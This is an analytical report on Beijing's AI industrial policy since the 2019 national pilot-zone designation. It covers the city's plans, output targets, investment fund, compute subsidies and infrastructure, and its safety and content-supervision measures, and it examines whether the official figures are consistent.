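# Beijing's national AI pilot zone and the city's AI industrial policy

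## The 2019 designation and what it gave Beijing

On 20 February 2019, China's Ministry of Science and Technology made Beijing the first "national new-generation AI innovation and development pilot zone" (试验区). The zone covers the whole city rather than a single industrial park. The designation makes Beijing a place where officials test AI policies and applications that other cities may later copy. The municipal government also runs its own, much larger AI industrial policy, with output targets, investment funds, subsidised computing power and research institutes. Much of that activity is in Haidian, the north-western district that is home to Tsinghua and Peking universities and many of the city's AI firms.

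The city announced the zone on the day the ministry approved it. According to Xinhua's *Beijing launches pilot zone for AI development* (2019), the municipal science and technology commission wanted government, universities and firms to coordinate their work, and hoped to make Beijing a major source of AI theory and talent. The commission also planned platforms for AI applications, and officials would learn from them what to regulate and how. Shen (2019), in *国家级人工智能试验区落户北京*, wrote that the city meant to explore issues including ethical standards and data sharing.

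### Who decides and who pays

The programme descends from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2017. According to Xinhua, the plan's goals included making AI a major new engine of economic growth by 2020 and, by 2030, making China a major centre of AI innovation and the world leader in the technology and its uses. The State Council sets such goals nationally, ministries write programmes under them, and local governments turn the programmes into projects and find money for them. Shen counted 15 ministries and commissions that helped guide the pilot zones, but the science ministry approved the cities.

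The municipal government set out its own arrangements in AI guidance with goals for 2020, which 斯百德产业政策研究院 (2022), an industrial-policy research institute, reprinted in a compilation of documents from the pilot zones. A city leader was to coordinate the science commission, the economy and information technology commission, the district governments, and the committees that ran the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area and Zhongguancun. Zhongguancun is a technology area that began in Haidian and now gives its name to science parks across the city. The city promised more budget money for basic research and directed start-ups to its Beijing Science and Technology Innovation Fund. It hoped to attract private capital through company-led funds and public–private partnerships.

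Districts add their own measures and grants. Haidian's government moved fastest, issuing *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 17 May, less than three months after the ministry's approval. Supporting the pilot zone is one of the measures' stated purposes.

A standing office for building Beijing into a science and technology centre links these levels. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's draft city regulation, *北京国际科技创新中心建设条例*, gives the office the job of coordinating central ministries, the city and the districts. The draft also requires the municipal government to seek the ministries' support and increase public funding. For AI, the commission's draft of the city's 2023–2025 plan, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, proposed a task force under the vice-mayor for science.

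### The ministry's letter

Beijing's municipal government applied for the zone, and the ministry replied with its *Letter of the Ministry of Science and Technology on Supporting the Building* (2019), number 27 in its series for the year, citing the State Council's 2017 plan as the basis. In the first point, the ministry gives its approval, saying that it supports Beijing in building the zone.

LexisNexis, the legal information company, summarised the other two points. In one, the ministry told Beijing to use its advantages in talent and technology, particularly its research institutes and concentration of AI experts, and to take a leading role. It asked for more research, more original work, wider demonstration of applications, and a number of results that were advanced by international standards. Beijing was to become a global cradle of AI innovation, and the zone a pillar of the city's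 advanced industries. In the other, the ministry called for deeper institutional reform to improve the conditions for AI development. LexisNexis's summary does not identify any institution or rule that the city should reform.

The summary also includes no sum of money, tax concession or power to depart from national law. This is weak evidence by itself, because a summary can omit a clause, but the rules that the ministry later wrote for the whole programme also suggest that the designation brought none of these. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has translated those rules in full.

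### The programme's rules

The ministry issued those rules, the *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), on 29 August, six months after it had approved Beijing. They describe a procedure that did not yet exist in published form when Beijing applied. They are still the best guide to what the ministry expected of a zone, which comes down to four tasks:

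1. Demonstrations. Cities put AI to use in fields that run from manufacturing, farming and logistics to medical care, urban management and care for the elderly.
2. Policy experiments. Cities try out rules on opening and protecting data, intellectual property, security management, recruitment of talent, finance and taxation, social security and international cooperation.
3. Social experiments. Researchers from several disciplines keep long-run records of how AI affects the behaviour of people and organisations, the structure of employment, and incomes.
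4. Infrastructure. Cities build networks, data centres and computing capacity, set up open platforms for AI development, and release public data in an orderly and secure way.

The third task is unusual because industrial programmes often fund applications and data centres but rarely have cities measure how the promoted technology affects jobs and pay.

To apply, a city needed a core AI industry of more than 5 billion yuan and AI-related industries of more than 20 billion, or about $0.7 billion and $2.9 billion at the exchange rate of the time. "Core AI industry" is an official statistical category that doesn't include every business that uses AI. The city also needed universities with AI schools or institutes, a national high-tech zone or its equivalent, data and cloud computing centres, an AI development plan and a special fund for AI. A few counties with strong AI industries could apply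 too. The ministry meant to build on places that already had an AI industry, and these conditions excluded cities that were starting from nothing.

The requirement of a special fund also shows that the city was expected to pay. It had to be spending on AI before it applied, and after approval the ministry expected the city government to increase investment and attract companies. The ministry offered support through "policies and resources" but named no amount. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020) lists financial support among the benefits that both central and local governments provide. That is compatible with the ministry's wording, since "resources" could well include national research grants, but the rules do not entitle a zone to any fixed sum.

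The ministry's rules also delegated no legal authority over taxation, social security or intellectual property, although all three are on the list of subjects for policy experiments. National law governs much of each, so a city that wanted to try a new data rule or a tax break had to work within its existing powers or persuade the central body responsible.

Supervision was light. The local government had to send the ministry a summary of the year's work by the end of each December, after the provincial science department had reviewed it. Beijing ranks as a province, so the reviewer would be the city's own science commission. The ministry promised to assess the zones "in due course", but it set no date and did not commit to publishing the results. It also promised to collect practices that worked and promote them as examples for the rest of the country.

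The ministry replaced these rules on 29 September 2020 with a revised version, also called *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020), which kept the target of about 20 zones by 2023. The opening part changed mainly in emphasis. In 2019 the ministry had defined the zones' work as integrating AI with the economy and society. The revision added solving major problems in AI science and in bringing research to market, and called for finance to be gathered in the same places as science and industry. These changes brought the programme closer to what the ministry had asked of Beijing from the start.

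### A second designation from another ministry

Beijing holds another national AI title that is easy to confuse with the 2019 one. In February 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology named the city a "national AI innovation and application pilot zone" (先导区, "application pilot zone" below). Xinhua Silk Road's *China supports establishment of five new national pilot zones for AI application* (2021) reported five new zones, which China Banking News listed as Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu. They joined Shanghai, Shenzhen and Jinan. The industry ministry chose core algorithms, basic software, smart infrastructure, manufacturing, connected vehicles and city management as Beijing's focus areas. It emphasized industrial use, whereas the science ministry's letter had focused on research.

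All eight cities held the science ministry's title by then. The table compares the two programmes. The approval dates come from *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, an appendix to a preprint.

| Science ministry's approval | Pilot zones | Of these, also application pilot zones by February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2019 | Beijing | Beijing |
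| 22 May 2019 | Shanghai | Shanghai |
| 17 October 2019 | Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Hefei | Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou |
| 2 November 2019 | Deqing county | none |
| 23 January 2020 | Chongqing, Chengdu, Xi'an, Jinan | Chengdu, Jinan |
| 3 September 2020 | Guangzhou, Wuhan | Guangzhou |
| 24 March 2021 | Suzhou, Changsha | none |
| 13 November 2021 | Zhengzhou, Shenyang, Harbin | none |

### What became of the label

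The list has 18 zones (17 cities and one county), against a target of about 20. Within three years of Beijing's approval, nearly all of China's large technology cities had the title, so it no longer distinguished them from one another.

Beijing's government also used the pilot-zone title less in its policies than many other local governments did. The compilation by 斯百德产业政策研究院 covers 17 of the zones as of January 2022. It contains a plan or set of policies named after the pilot zone for ten of them, including Tianjin, Hefei, Chongqing and Suzhou. For Beijing, it has only the general guidance on AI and Haidian's fifteen measures. It has no document named after the zone for Shanghai, Shenzhen or Guangzhou either. The compilation is unofficial and may have gaps, but the pattern makes sense because a city with a large AI industry and its own plans had less need to organise its policy around the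 ministry's title.

The city still used the title when it drafted its plan for 2023–2025. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission named both the pilot zone and the application pilot zone in the draft's opening sentence and again in a passage on institutional reform. The only specific work it tied to the 2019 zone was research on ethical and safety norms for AI and on the governance of AI in society. In the abridged English version of the adopted plan, the Beijing Municipal Government kept the work on ethics but did not mention the zone.

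Later documents cite newer sources of authority than the 2019 designation. The *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, a plan by three city bodies to spread AI through other industries, cites the national "AI+" plans and the city's own 2023 plan in its preamble. The science commission's draft plan for AI in scientific research, *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, opens with the aim of making Beijing a globally influential source of AI innovation and doesn't mention the pilot zone in its preamble or list of goals. In July 2026 the science commission of Shijingshan, a district in western Beijing, placed its draft AI plan, *石景山区“十五五”时期人工智能产业发展规划* (2026), under two other zones, one for "future digital space" and one for rules on data. Chinese officials state the authority for a plan in its preamble, and they seem to have stopped using the 2019 designation for that purpose.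 Preambles are weak evidence, though, and the city may still be filing its yearly reports.

### Estimates of the effect

Economists have tried to measure what the pilot zones achieved with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in some outcome in the chosen cities, before and after the designation, and subtract the change in the unchosen cities over the same years. What remains is the estimated effect:

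effect = (chosen after − chosen before) − (unchosen after − unchosen before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all cities equally, such as a national boom. It gives the right answer only if the chosen cities would have kept pace with the others without being picked by the ministry.

Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, applied the method to 283 cities from 2010 to 2023. They used a composite index to measure urban resilience, roughly a city's capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. They found that the designation raised the index by 0.038 points, which cannot be translated into output, jobs or firms. Resilience is also quite different from what the ministry asked of Beijing.

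Ren and He (2025), in *城市数智化发展与企业新质生产力*, followed 2,860 firms listed on China's domestic stock markets from 2016 to 2022. They found that designation had a positive effect on firms' "new quality productive forces", an official phrase for growth that comes from new technology. The effect was stronger in high-tech firms and in regions with a better business environment. The channels they identified included more government subsidy for digital work, an inflow of skilled staff, firms' own digital upgrading and more efficient supply chains. If subsidy is one of the channels, part of the measured effect comes from public spending, which a city could have undertaken without the designation.

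The ministry's way of choosing cities is a problem for both studies. Its entry conditions selected cities with large AI industries, which were best placed to gain from any later advance in AI even without the designation. A second ministry also gave eight cities a second AI programme, the application pilot zone, within the years that both studies cover. Unless a study separates the two programmes, its estimate of the first programme's effect includes the effect of the second.

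Even a sound average would reveal little about the effect on Beijing. If Beijing were one of 17 chosen cities that count equally, an average gain of 0.038 would be consistent with no gain in Beijing and 0.040 in each of the other sixteen. Beijing was also far from typical. According to a municipal count in the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence nod from China’s science ministry puts Beijing tech park*, the city had more than a quarter of China's AI companies in March 2019, a month after the designation and too soon for it to have drawn them there. To estimate the effect on Beijing, an economist would need a similar city that the ministry had not designated, but the ministry gave the nearest candidates, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, the same title before the end of 2019.

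## The city's plans, targets and money, 2023 to 2026

Beijing's current series of AI plans began on 30 May 2023. At the closing ceremony of that year's Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference, the city announced a plan for 2023–2025 and a set of measures on general-purpose AI, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). In later documents, the city shifted its emphasis from building models to using them and raised its targets.

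### What each plan added

The 2023–2025 plan covers the whole industry. The city's abridged English version, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), lists 16 tasks, from basic theory and domestic chips to recruitment and research ethics, but no output target. Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023), a news report on the adopted plan, gives a target of 300 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2025, with growth of more than 10% a year. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's earlier draft had the same figures, along with targets of more than 1 trillion yuan for the wider industry around the core and five to ten new unicorns (private start-ups worth over $1 billion).

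The measures on general-purpose AI have 21 items and focus on large models. Beijing Municipal Government (2023) promised help with compute, training data and tools for evaluating models. It also chose six fields in which to try the technology: government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, autonomous driving and city management.

The "AI+" plan followed in July 2024. Its planners, led by the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform, chose five fields for large benchmark projects (robotics, education, healthcare, culture and transport) and ten for pilots, including the power grid and the courts. Each field has a responsible department. By the end of 2025 the planners wanted three to five foundation models (general models that others can adapt), 100 excellent industry models and 1,000 "industry success stories", which is a loose measure. Teams compete for the projects,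 and the city picks one team for each benchmark project and up to three for each pilot. It then pays a share of the investment, up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million).

The city published a plan with nine initiatives on 5 January 2026. The plan aims for the core AI industry to pass 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). Yang Xiuling, director of the development and reform commission, also announced targets of more than ten newly listed AI companies, over 20 unicorns and a computing cluster with more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

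Two more specialised documents followed in the summer. The first was a plan for AI in scientific research for 2026–2028, with 18 tasks and six priority fields, including high-energy physics, quantum technology and crop and livestock breeding. In its *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026), Beijing Municipal Government put most weight on autonomous laboratories, where AI runs the whole cycle of an experiment, and promised standards, evaluation and funding for them. The document has no numerical targets like those in the draft of an earlier plan for 2025–2027, in which the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission aimed to apply AI in at least four fields, produce at least eight benchmark cases and serve at least 100 organisations.

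The second document, issued on 23 July, contains ten measures on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The city's press office (2026) published the officials' explanation in *新政加持！北京智能体发展跑出“加速度”*. The city will support research on agents and devices with built-in agents, and will make it easier for one person to run a company with AI doing most of the work. Each district will choose at least one field to specialise in. The city will now pay up to 100 million yuan for a single project, twice the limit in the "AI+" plan.

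The city's five-year plans for 2026–2030 cover AI alongside other industries. The plan for the industrial system as a whole, *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划* (2026), sets a target of more than 90% uptake for agents and new smart devices by 2030. The city issued two more plans on 9 September. The plan for high-end industries, *北京市“十五五”时期高精尖产业发展规划* (2026), describes AI as a "new pillar industry" alongside green technology. The digital economy plan, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划* (2026), sets a target for models to generate 20 million tokens (the small pieces of text that they process) per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2030, up from 5 million in 2025. None of the three plans sets a target for AI output in yuan.

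### What the output figures count

The city has used several labels for the size of its AI industry.

| Period | Billion yuan | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | nearly 350 | core AI industries | reported |
| First half of 2025 | 215.22 | output of the AI sector | reported |
| 2025 | 300 | core AI industry | target set in 2023 |
| 2025 | over 450 | AI industry scale | reported |
| 2026 | over 550 | AI industry scale | target |
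| Within two years of January 2026 | over 1,000 | core AI industry | target |

The 2024 figure comes from Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025), which also put Beijing's share of the national total at half. China Daily (2025) took the half-year figure from an industry white paper. The science commission gave Beijing Youth Daily the 2025 total for *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026). The 2026 target is in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026).

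If these figures are right, the city passed its 2025 target a year early and ended 2025 at least 50% above it. The target was modest, since an industry of about 225 billion yuan in 2022 would have reached 300 billion in 2025 by growing 10% a year.

That comparison only works if "core AI industry" and "AI industry scale" are the same category, and the growth rates suggest they are. Growth from 350 billion yuan in 2024 to 450 billion in 2025 is about 29%. The white paper reported growth of 25.3% for the first half of 2025, which implies about 172 billion yuan for the first half of 2024 and 178 billion for the second. The second half of 2025 would then have had to grow by about 32%, which is faster than the first half but believable. If the city had switched from counting the core industry to counting the much wider one, the total should have jumped by far more.

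None of the plans defines "AI industry", not even the high-end industry plan, which has an appendix explaining eleven other terms. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of a large internet company's business the city counts as AI, or whether it has changed the boundary as more companies adopted the technology.

"Scale" almost certainly means revenue, or something close to it, and not value added, which is what GDP measures. The Beijing News (2026), in *北京发布“十五五”时期高精尖产业发展规划和数字经济发展规划*, quoted an official who put the scale of the city's information technology industry at over 4 trillion yuan and that of its health industry at over 1 trillion. Together that is about as much as Beijing's entire GDP. But according to the high-end industry plan, all high-end industries produced only 34.6% of GDP in 2025. Revenue counts the same work more than once. If a chip firm sells to a cloud company and the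 cloud company sells computing time to a model developer, the price of the chips can be counted in all three firms' revenue. The 450 billion yuan therefore does not measure AI's share of the city's economy.

All the output figures come from the city, and no outside body has published its own. The number of companies is easier to check. China Daily reported over 2,500 AI enterprises in Beijing, and Xinhua quoted a national total of more than 5,300 from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Beijing therefore has about 47% of the country's AI companies, close to the half the city claims.

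### When the trillion is due

The industry would grow 22% if it went from 450 billion yuan to 550 billion in 2026. It would then have to grow another 82% in 2027 to reach 1 trillion by the end of that year. At an even pace over both years, it would have to grow 49% a year.

Different definitions can't easily explain this gap. Wang (2026), writing in China City News, and Xinhua both used the term "core industry" for the trillion-yuan goal. If the 550 billion yuan covers a broader category, the core industry is smaller than that and must grow even more to reach the goal. The two targets are consistent only if the city expects exceptional growth in 2027 or plans to count more companies as core. Different departments may also have set the targets without reconciling the numbers.

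The September plans imply a later date. The high-end industry plan targets five industrial clusters worth at least 1 trillion yuan each by 2030, up from three in 2025. Officials told The Beijing News that they hoped AI and green technology would become new clusters of that size, which would bring the total to five. The AI industry would need to grow 17% a year from 2025 to reach 1 trillion yuan in 2030. If it kept growing at the 22% planned for 2026, it would get there around 2029.

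This does not amount to a formal postponement. The city has not withdrawn the January goal, and an industry that passed 1 trillion yuan in 2027 would also meet the 2030 target. But the five-year plan now requires much less, and even there the number of clusters is an "expected" target rather than a "binding" one. (Only the targets for energy use and carbon emissions in that plan are binding.)

The September plan also casts doubt on whether the city met the 2023 draft's target for the wider AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2025. If officials still hoped in September 2026 that AI would become a trillion-yuan cluster, either the wider industry had missed that target or they were using "cluster" to mean something closer to the core industry.

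### The municipal AI fund

Grants of 50 or 100 million yuan go to particular projects, and the city does not take shares in return. The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund instead buys stakes in companies, so the city can get its money back if they succeed. The fund pays out money after approving an investment, sometimes much later. By the end of April 2026, Beijing Youth Daily reported, it had approved 6.458 billion yuan for 64 projects, an average of about 100 million each. It had paid out 4.613 billion, or 71% of the approved amount.

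These sums are far larger than the fund's early ones. In March 2024, *Beijing goes all out to fund AI tech* (Du, 2024) quoted a city official as saying that the initial phase covered 26 projects and totaled 350 million yuan, or about 13 million each.

The fund's full size is uncertain. Yicai's *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups* reports that in February 2025 an official announced a municipal fund of up to 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics, lasting up to 15 years. The city had already registered a separate robotics fund with a 10 billion yuan target, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Accelerates Development of Its Humanoid Robotics Industry* (2024). The 100 billion yuan may be the combined limit for several funds. Either way, the AI fund has so far paid out less than 5% of that amount. Beijing Youth Daily does not name the fund's manager,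 so it is unclear who chooses the companies.

On 1 November 2024 the fund bought 1.49% of Zhipu, a developer of large models, after an earlier investment that March. Xinmei Shen, in *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders*, found the purchase in a corporate database, which listed new capital of 465,090 yuan. The fund must have paid much more than that, because Zhipu was a unicorn and that price would value the whole company at only about 31 million yuan, or a little over $4 million. The listed figure is probably the face value of the new shares.

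Districts also spend their own money. In its draft AI measures, *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, Haidian offered up to 300 million yuan a year for research, with at most 30 million per project, plus subsidies for compute and data.

### Did the fund draw in 40 billion yuan?

Beijing Youth Daily also reported that the municipal fund had drawn in more than 40 billion yuan of "social capital", a Chinese official term for money from outside the government budget. This money can come from state-owned companies, so it is not necessarily private. The reported total would be nearly nine yuan for each yuan the fund had paid.

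The newspaper does not explain how the city calculated the figure, but total AI financing in Beijing provides a rough check. The city's AI companies raised 28 billion yuan in 243 deals in 2025. Even if all of that went to companies in the fund's portfolio and none came from the fund itself, at least 12 billion of the 40 billion yuan would have to date from 2024 or the first four months of 2026.

That is possible, because financing rose steeply in 2026. The city's press office reported over 95 billion yuan for the first half of the year. If the money arrived evenly, about 63 billion had come in by the end of April, and the 40 billion would equal some 44% of everything Beijing's AI companies had raised since the start of 2025. A fund that had invested in most of the city's best-known start-ups could reach that figure by adding up what all the other investors in those companies had put in.

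The fund didn't necessarily cause the others to invest. Zhipu was already a prominent start-up in November 2024, and a fund controlled by the Shenzhen government bought shares too. Many investors would probably have backed companies like Zhipu without Beijing's money.

A public fund can plausibly attract other investors' capital. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, describe Chinese government funds as a combination of private venture capital and traditional innovation policy. They attribute much of venture capital's value to investors' deep knowledge of a technology and long relationships with founders. If a city fund has that knowledge, its decision to invest may reassure investors who lack it. Measuring this effect would require comparing the 64 projects with similar ones that the fund turned down. Without that comparison, the 40 billion yuan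 is best treated as an upper limit on the capital the fund attracted.

The fund has also become small relative to the market. Its payments over more than two years equal about 5% of what Beijing's AI companies raised in the first half of 2026.

Beijing's share of national AI financing seems to have fallen from over 40% in 2025, according to Beijing Youth Daily, to over 30% in the first half of 2026, according to the press office. These shares imply a national total of at most 70 billion yuan or so in 2025 and roughly 300 billion in the following half-year. Beijing's companies raised more than three times as much in those six months as in the whole of 2025, but companies elsewhere in China increased their financing even faster. The shares may not be fully comparable, because the 2025 figure refers to investment deals, while the 2026 one may include money from stock market listings. As many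 of the city's AI companies listed in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

### Safety and supervision

The city has called its approach to regulation "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) throughout this period. In Chinese policy, the phrase means that regulators give a new business room to develop and step in as risks become clear. It appears in the 2023 plan and measures and again in the digital economy plan of September 2026.

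Much of the city's work in 2023 was helping companies comply with national rules. Providers of certain online services have to file their algorithms with the authorities, registering what each algorithm does and how. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment. The city's 2023 measures offered companies regular contact and guidance to help them through both procedures. The city planned to try the inclusive and prudent approach first in parts of Zhongguancun.

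Generative AI models also go through a filing process, and the city treats the number filed as a sign of industrial strength. The science commission told Beijing Youth Daily that 241 models had been filed, the most of any Chinese city, and presented the count alongside its figures for output and unicorns. Officials thus have reason to want more filings to promote the industry as well as to supervise it.

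The 2023 plan provides for ethics reviews of research and for training in how to conduct them. After an institution reviews a high-risk project, outside experts are to check its conclusion. This is one of the few provisions under which someone other than the developer examines a decision before the work goes ahead.

The 2024 "AI+" plan covers a different kind of safety, "content security", as one of its ten pilot fields. The city wanted a large model that could automatically review text, images, audio and video on a huge scale, and it gave the job to the municipal Party committee's internet office and the police. The model was meant to help platforms comply with China's content rules at lower labour cost. CSET's introduction to its translation of the plan lists censorship among the plan's applications. The plan also includes a "regulatory sandbox" for data, in which companies try out a practice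 under supervision.

The city's concerns about AI agents were more technical. In the July 2026 measures, it promised to prevent malicious use and to develop models that help supervise other models. It also wants to improve shared services for finding vulnerabilities in agents, testing and certifying their security, and staging mock attacks on them. Officials presented these as services for companies to use and did not announce a test that an agent must pass before release.

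The digital economy plan goes furthest in addressing AI's risks. The city intends to strengthen ethics reviews and the filing of generative AI services, and to build a laboratory and test ranges where specialists attack models to find their weaknesses. It plans to monitor risks such as model failures and interruptions to computing power, and to prepare emergency responses. The plan also provides for research into explaining how AI systems reach their results, and for the public's right to know about algorithmic decisions and to appeal them. It also commits the city to respond to AI's effects on employment.

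These commitments are much less precise than the industrial ones. The three five-year plans contain 45 indicators, counting repeats, and none measures AI safety. The city has numerical targets for robots per 10,000 people and for the use of AI in schools, but none for security tests, ethics reviews or successful appeals. The digital economy plan includes work on a municipal AI law, which could turn some of the promises into legal duties, but it gives no date.

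## Compute and data supplied or subsidised by the city

The output targets in these plans depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Companies can rent it from cloud providers without the city's help, but it is expensive. China Electronics News pointed out that an extra user costs an ordinary internet service almost nothing, whereas every request to a large model uses compute. ByteDance can pay for this from advertising and Tencent from games, but independent developers depend on investors. Zhipu, one of the companies in the city's AI fund, made an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan (about $450 million) in 2025, and its gross margin fell from 56.3% to 41.0%.

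Another argument for a public cluster is that start-ups can share it. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place, constantly exchanging results, but a start-up may need them for only a few months, so one cluster can serve many companies in turn.

Officials also have an industrial motive. Haidian's science park committee wrote in the drafting note to its 2025 subsidy rules that compute subsidies should cut developers' research costs and help Chinese technology advance. Without a subsidy, developers have little reason to move working software from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones.

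### Public centres and rented capacity

In its draft of the 2023–2025 plan, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission proposed two public facilities, an AI public computing centre in Haidian district and a digital economy computing centre in Chaoyang district. It also proposed a "compute partner" scheme, under which the city would pool capacity rented from cloud companies and open it to AI developers. A single scheduling platform would send jobs to several clouds, including machines in Hebei, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia.

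The Haidian centre seems to have become the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025), construction began on 15 September 2023, and a cluster of 3,500 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second) started running in March 2024. By March 2025 the platform had passed 10,000 petaflops and was the largest single cluster in the city. Its operators reported that over 99% of training jobs in a year ran to completion, which matters because a hardware failure can interrupt a run that has already cost millions.

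The city's later reports give totals for all its compute and do not separate out the Chaoyang centre.

| Date | Petaflops | What the figure covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 3,500 | Public platform | reported |
| March 2025 | over 10,000 | Public platform | reported |
| End of 2025 | 45,000 | City's AI compute | target set in 2024 |
| End of 2025 | over 60,000 | City's total, with some capacity in other provinces | reported |
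| Mid-2026 | 82,000 | City's AI compute | reported |
| End of 2026 | 132,000 | City's AI compute | implied target |
| 2027 | about 200,000 | City's total | target |

The city's compute plan for 2024–2027 set the 2025 target, as summarised in China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Value Added in Digital Economy Exceeds 2.4 Trillion Yuan in 2025* (2026) gives the year-end total, which is a third above the target, though the capacity in other provinces may account for some of the excess. Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026) gives the mid-2026 figure and the plan to add another 50,000 petaflops by December. China Daily (2026) reported the 2027 target.

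To reach 200,000 petaflops by the end of 2027, the city has to add about 39,000 every six months. It added 22,000 in the first half of 2026.

The city's reports do not state the numerical precision behind these figures, and a chip is faster when it works with less precise numbers. If the figures are for 16-bit numbers, a common choice, one petaflop is about the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, and Beijing's mid-2026 total equals roughly 83,000 of those chips.

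The total also seems to leave out much of the compute that Beijing's companies use. China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the trade-promotion body CCPIT's summary of a government report. Beijing's 60,000 petaflops would be less than 4% of that. Yet Zhang Jinrui, an official at the city's economy and information technology bureau, told The Beijing News that Beijing accounted for more than half of the tokens processed in China. Beijing's companies probably run most of their models on machines elsewhere that the city does not count.

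### The "Galaxy" corridor

The city wants to organise more of this distant capacity itself. The digital economy plan of September 2026 includes a "Galaxy" compute corridor (银河算廊), with very large clusters in Beijing's outer districts of Yanqing and Changping, Wuqing in Tianjin, Zhangjiakou and Langfang in Hebei, and parts of Inner Mongolia and Shanxi. A scheduling hub is to distribute work among them. One reason to build in the western regions is that they have plenty of wind and solar power. The city requires new AI computing centres to run entirely on green electricity.

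The plan limits network delay to 1 millisecond within Beijing, 3 in the surrounding area and 5 in the west. Short delays matter most for applications that must answer users immediately. Training can tolerate longer delays between the developer and the cluster, provided that the chips are close together. China Daily reported in January that the city would also seek training capacity in Ningxia and Qinghai. Capacity in Qinghai suits training better than instant replies because the province's capital is some 1,300 kilometres from Beijing. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal would take more than 6 milliseconds even in a straight line.

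The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）* offered support for converting inefficient data centres in the city into AI computing centres, or grants for cutting their energy use, but not both for the same site. It set a target for 2027 of reducing the average ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the electricity used by its computers to below 1.35. The ratio was still 1.40 in 2025, and the digital economy plan now sets the same target for 2030 and makes it binding.

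### How much runs on Chinese chips?

The city has not published the share of its AI computing capacity that uses Chinese-made chips. In April 2024 it drafted a subsidy for companies that bought Chinese-made graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, and aimed for self-sufficiency in AI computing infrastructure by 2027, according to the South China Morning Post. The adopted compute plan has a narrower goal, which is for Beijing to be able to build AI computing centres entirely from technology under Chinese control by 2027. The city could meet that goal even if most of its existing machines still had foreign chips.

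Shanghai has set a more testable target. Its 2025 plan, which the semiconductor news site Laoyaoba published in full, also aims for 200,000 petaflops by 2027 but requires more than 70% of that capacity to be under Chinese control. Beijing has targets for total capacity and for a large cluster of Chinese chips, but they do not specify what share of capacity must be under Chinese control.

One district agency pays directly for the switch to Chinese AI chips. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南* offers cloud companies up to 10% of the price of servers with these chips, capped at 10 million yuan a year. The company has to use the servers for at least five customers, which should stop it from collecting the money and leaving them idle.

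### Vouchers for compute

The city's main subsidy is the compute voucher, which pays part of a company's bill for rented compute. Zhang told reporters in January 2026 that Beijing had spent over 700 million yuan on compute subsidies since 2023 and had cut costs by more than 15% for nearly 100 companies. That averages about 7 million yuan per company and implies that their combined bills were at most about 4.7 billion yuan.

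The municipal rules for compute vouchers have changed every year. Under its 2024 guide for applicants, the economy and information technology bureau covered up to 20% of a contract, with a limit of 2 million yuan per company a year. The 2025 guide excluded small users by requiring a compute bill of at least 80 million yuan for projects to train a large model and 20 million yuan for projects to develop a general-purpose agent. The 2026 guide, *算力券政策申报说明*, made some of them eligible again, with four separate rates. Districts run their own schemes, including those described in Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* and in a draft for the city sub-centre, the area in eastern Beijing to which the municipal government has moved.

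| Scheme | Largest share of bill | Cap per applicant, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| City 2026: new-type research institutes | 50% | 30 |
| City 2026: industrial AI projects with contracts of at least 20 million yuan | 20% | 5 |
| City 2026: open-source projects | 20% | 1 |
| City 2026: newly registered models and agents | 10% | 0.3 |
| Haidian, 2025 draft: Chinese compute | 50% | 20 |
| Economic-Technological Development Area, 2026 | 30% | 20 |
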